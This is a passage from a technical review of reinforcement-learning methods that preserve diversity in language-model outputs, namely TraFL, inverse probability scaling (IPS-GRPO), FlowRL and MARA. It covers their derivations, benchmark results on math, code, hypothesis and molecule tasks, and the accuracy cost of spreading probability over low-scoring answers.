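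The implemented loss also differs from the exact one. A diffusion model does not provide exact path probabilities, so TraFL hides random tokens in a finished answer and averages the log-probabilities the model assigns to the original tokens. This compares finished answers, and Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not enforce the intended split of probability among the paths to an answer, even though they set out to solve trajectory locking. They also subtract the group's mean reward, and a normaliser that depends only on the prompt cannot fully compensate for this.

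The experiments with TraFL used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with five answers per prompt and rewards of 0 or 1. The table gives pass@5 in per cent on MATH-500 and three programming benchmarks, with answers limited to 256 or 512 tokens.

| Benchmark | Maximum length | Before | After TraFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 256 | 50.2 | 54.6 |
| HumanEval | 256 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| HumanEval | 512 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
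| MBPP | 256 | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| MBPP | 512 | 59.2 | 62.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 256 | 53.8 | 62.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 512 | 61.4 | 66.3 |

The fourth main benchmark is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. TraFL gained an average of 2.0 points across the eight settings of the four benchmarks and was the only method to improve in all eight. ESPO fell below the starting model in two settings, and JustGRPO did so in several. Averaged over these benchmarks, TraFL scored higher than ESPO and JustGRPO from pass@1 to pass@16, so its gains with many samples did not reduce its accuracy with one. ESPO did better than TraFL on one held-out mathematics test with short answers.

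Ahmadi and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5.4, to compare the variety of methods in sets of 16 answers. Counting only correct answers, it rated TraFL's set more varied than the original model's on 12.4% of MATH-500 problems and less varied on 5.1%, with ties on the rest. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 31.2% and 19.3%. ESPO showed no significant gain over the original model on either benchmark. TraFL's lead may come partly from having more correct answers, since a larger set is more likely to include a second method.

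The improvements are consistent, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trajectory balance. ESPO and JustGRPO differ from TraFL in how they estimate likelihoods and, for programming, in their training data. Testing the loss would require a run with the same likelihood estimate and a plain KL penalty of the same strength.

### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

Sinha and colleagues remove the reference from the target. Their inverse probability scaling replaces the reward r_i by r_i/q_i, and treats the q_i in the denominator as a constant when taking the gradient. The average scaled reward is R, the sum of all the r_i, so the ordinary gradient moves each logit at the rate

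dφ_i/dt = q_i (r_i/q_i − R) = r_i − R q_i

With non-negative rewards that are not all zero, this rate is zero for every i when

q_i = r_i / R

Sinha and colleagues prove that the flow converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. For two outcomes with equal rewards, the log-ratio changes at the rate −R (q_i − q_j), where R is the total reward, so the ratio of their probabilities moves toward 1. Under the replicator equation with the same scaled scores, the probabilities change at the rate r_i − R q_i, and their distance from the resting point shrinks in proportion to exp(−Rt).

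Sinha and colleagues write the objective as the expected value of r_i/q_i, but this equals the total reward R for every distribution, so its gradient is zero. Treating the q_i in the denominator as a constant instead gives the gradient of the sum of r_i log q_i. That sum equals −R times the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution to q, plus a constant. The nonlinear term is therefore a logarithm, which falls without limit as the probability of any rewarded outcome approaches zero.

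The algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group, with a lower limit on the estimate to prevent extreme weights. An outcome that doesn't appear in the group gets no boost. The method also needs outcomes that repeat, because if every answer in a group is different, all the estimates are equal and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the scaling.

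On the two-dimensional grid with four high-reward regions, IPS-GRPO found all four, and its distance from the reward-proportional distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, with the distance falling from 0.00052 to 0.00037. On the grid with two equally rewarded goals, IPS-GRPO kept visiting both but used only a few of the paths to each.

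The hypothesis experiments use the HypoSpace benchmark, where all valid hypotheses receive equal reward, so the target is an even spread over them. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model recovered. FlowRL is an earlier method that trains ordinary language models towards a reward-tilted distribution.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
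| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are large but sensitive to the settings. On causal graphs, recovery was 17.6% with groups of 4 and 43.9% with groups of 16, but fell to 25.6% with groups of 32 and the same lower limit. FlowRL's results show that a spread-out optimum does not guarantee spread-out samples. When rewards are equal, its target keeps the reference's relative probabilities among valid hypotheses, and training may not reach even that target.

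The molecule experiments used graded rewards between 0 and 1 for binding to a coronavirus protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. With 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, while REINVENT, an established method, found 5,695. Above 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. On a harder task that allowed only certain reactions and 5,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found about one.

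The resting point can't explain much of this, because it makes a molecule that scores 0.85 only 6% more likely than one that scores 0.80. The benefit probably comes from wider search during training. The comparison also replaces REINVENT's whole learning rule and includes no run of GRPO without the scaling, so it is unclear how much the scaling contributed.

### What mediocre alternatives cost

Spreading probability evenly over correct answers does not lower accuracy when every outcome earns either 1 or 0, but with graded scores, keeping mediocre alternatives lowers the average score. The table gives the optimum of each objective for the exact method, the shortcut and the guess, with the same reference as before and a MARA threshold of 0.85.

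| Objective | Exact method | Shortcut | Guess | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Reverse-KL penalty, λ = 0.2 | 19.7% | 59.7% | 20.6% | 0.76 |
| Reverse-KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 1.00 |
| Forward-KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 98.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| MARA, λ = 0.01 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | 0.95 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.91 |

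The expected score lost under inverse probability scaling depends on how many low-scoring outcomes there are. If the guess can take a hundred different forms, each scoring 0.1, they together take 84% of the probability and the expected score falls to 0.24. Adding 1 to each of the original three scores, which leaves the replicator flow unchanged, would raise the guess's probability from 5% to 22%. The method therefore requires a meaningful zero for the rewards and a sensible list of outcomes. Sinha and colleagues warn that more diversity can preserve low-quality modes if the reward does not penalise them enough.

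Whether the lower average matters depends on how the samples are used. Someone who takes a single answer gets 0.91 on average instead of 1.00. A chemist who can test a thousand molecules, or a programmer with a reliable set of tests, can discard the poor samples and may gain from the variety.
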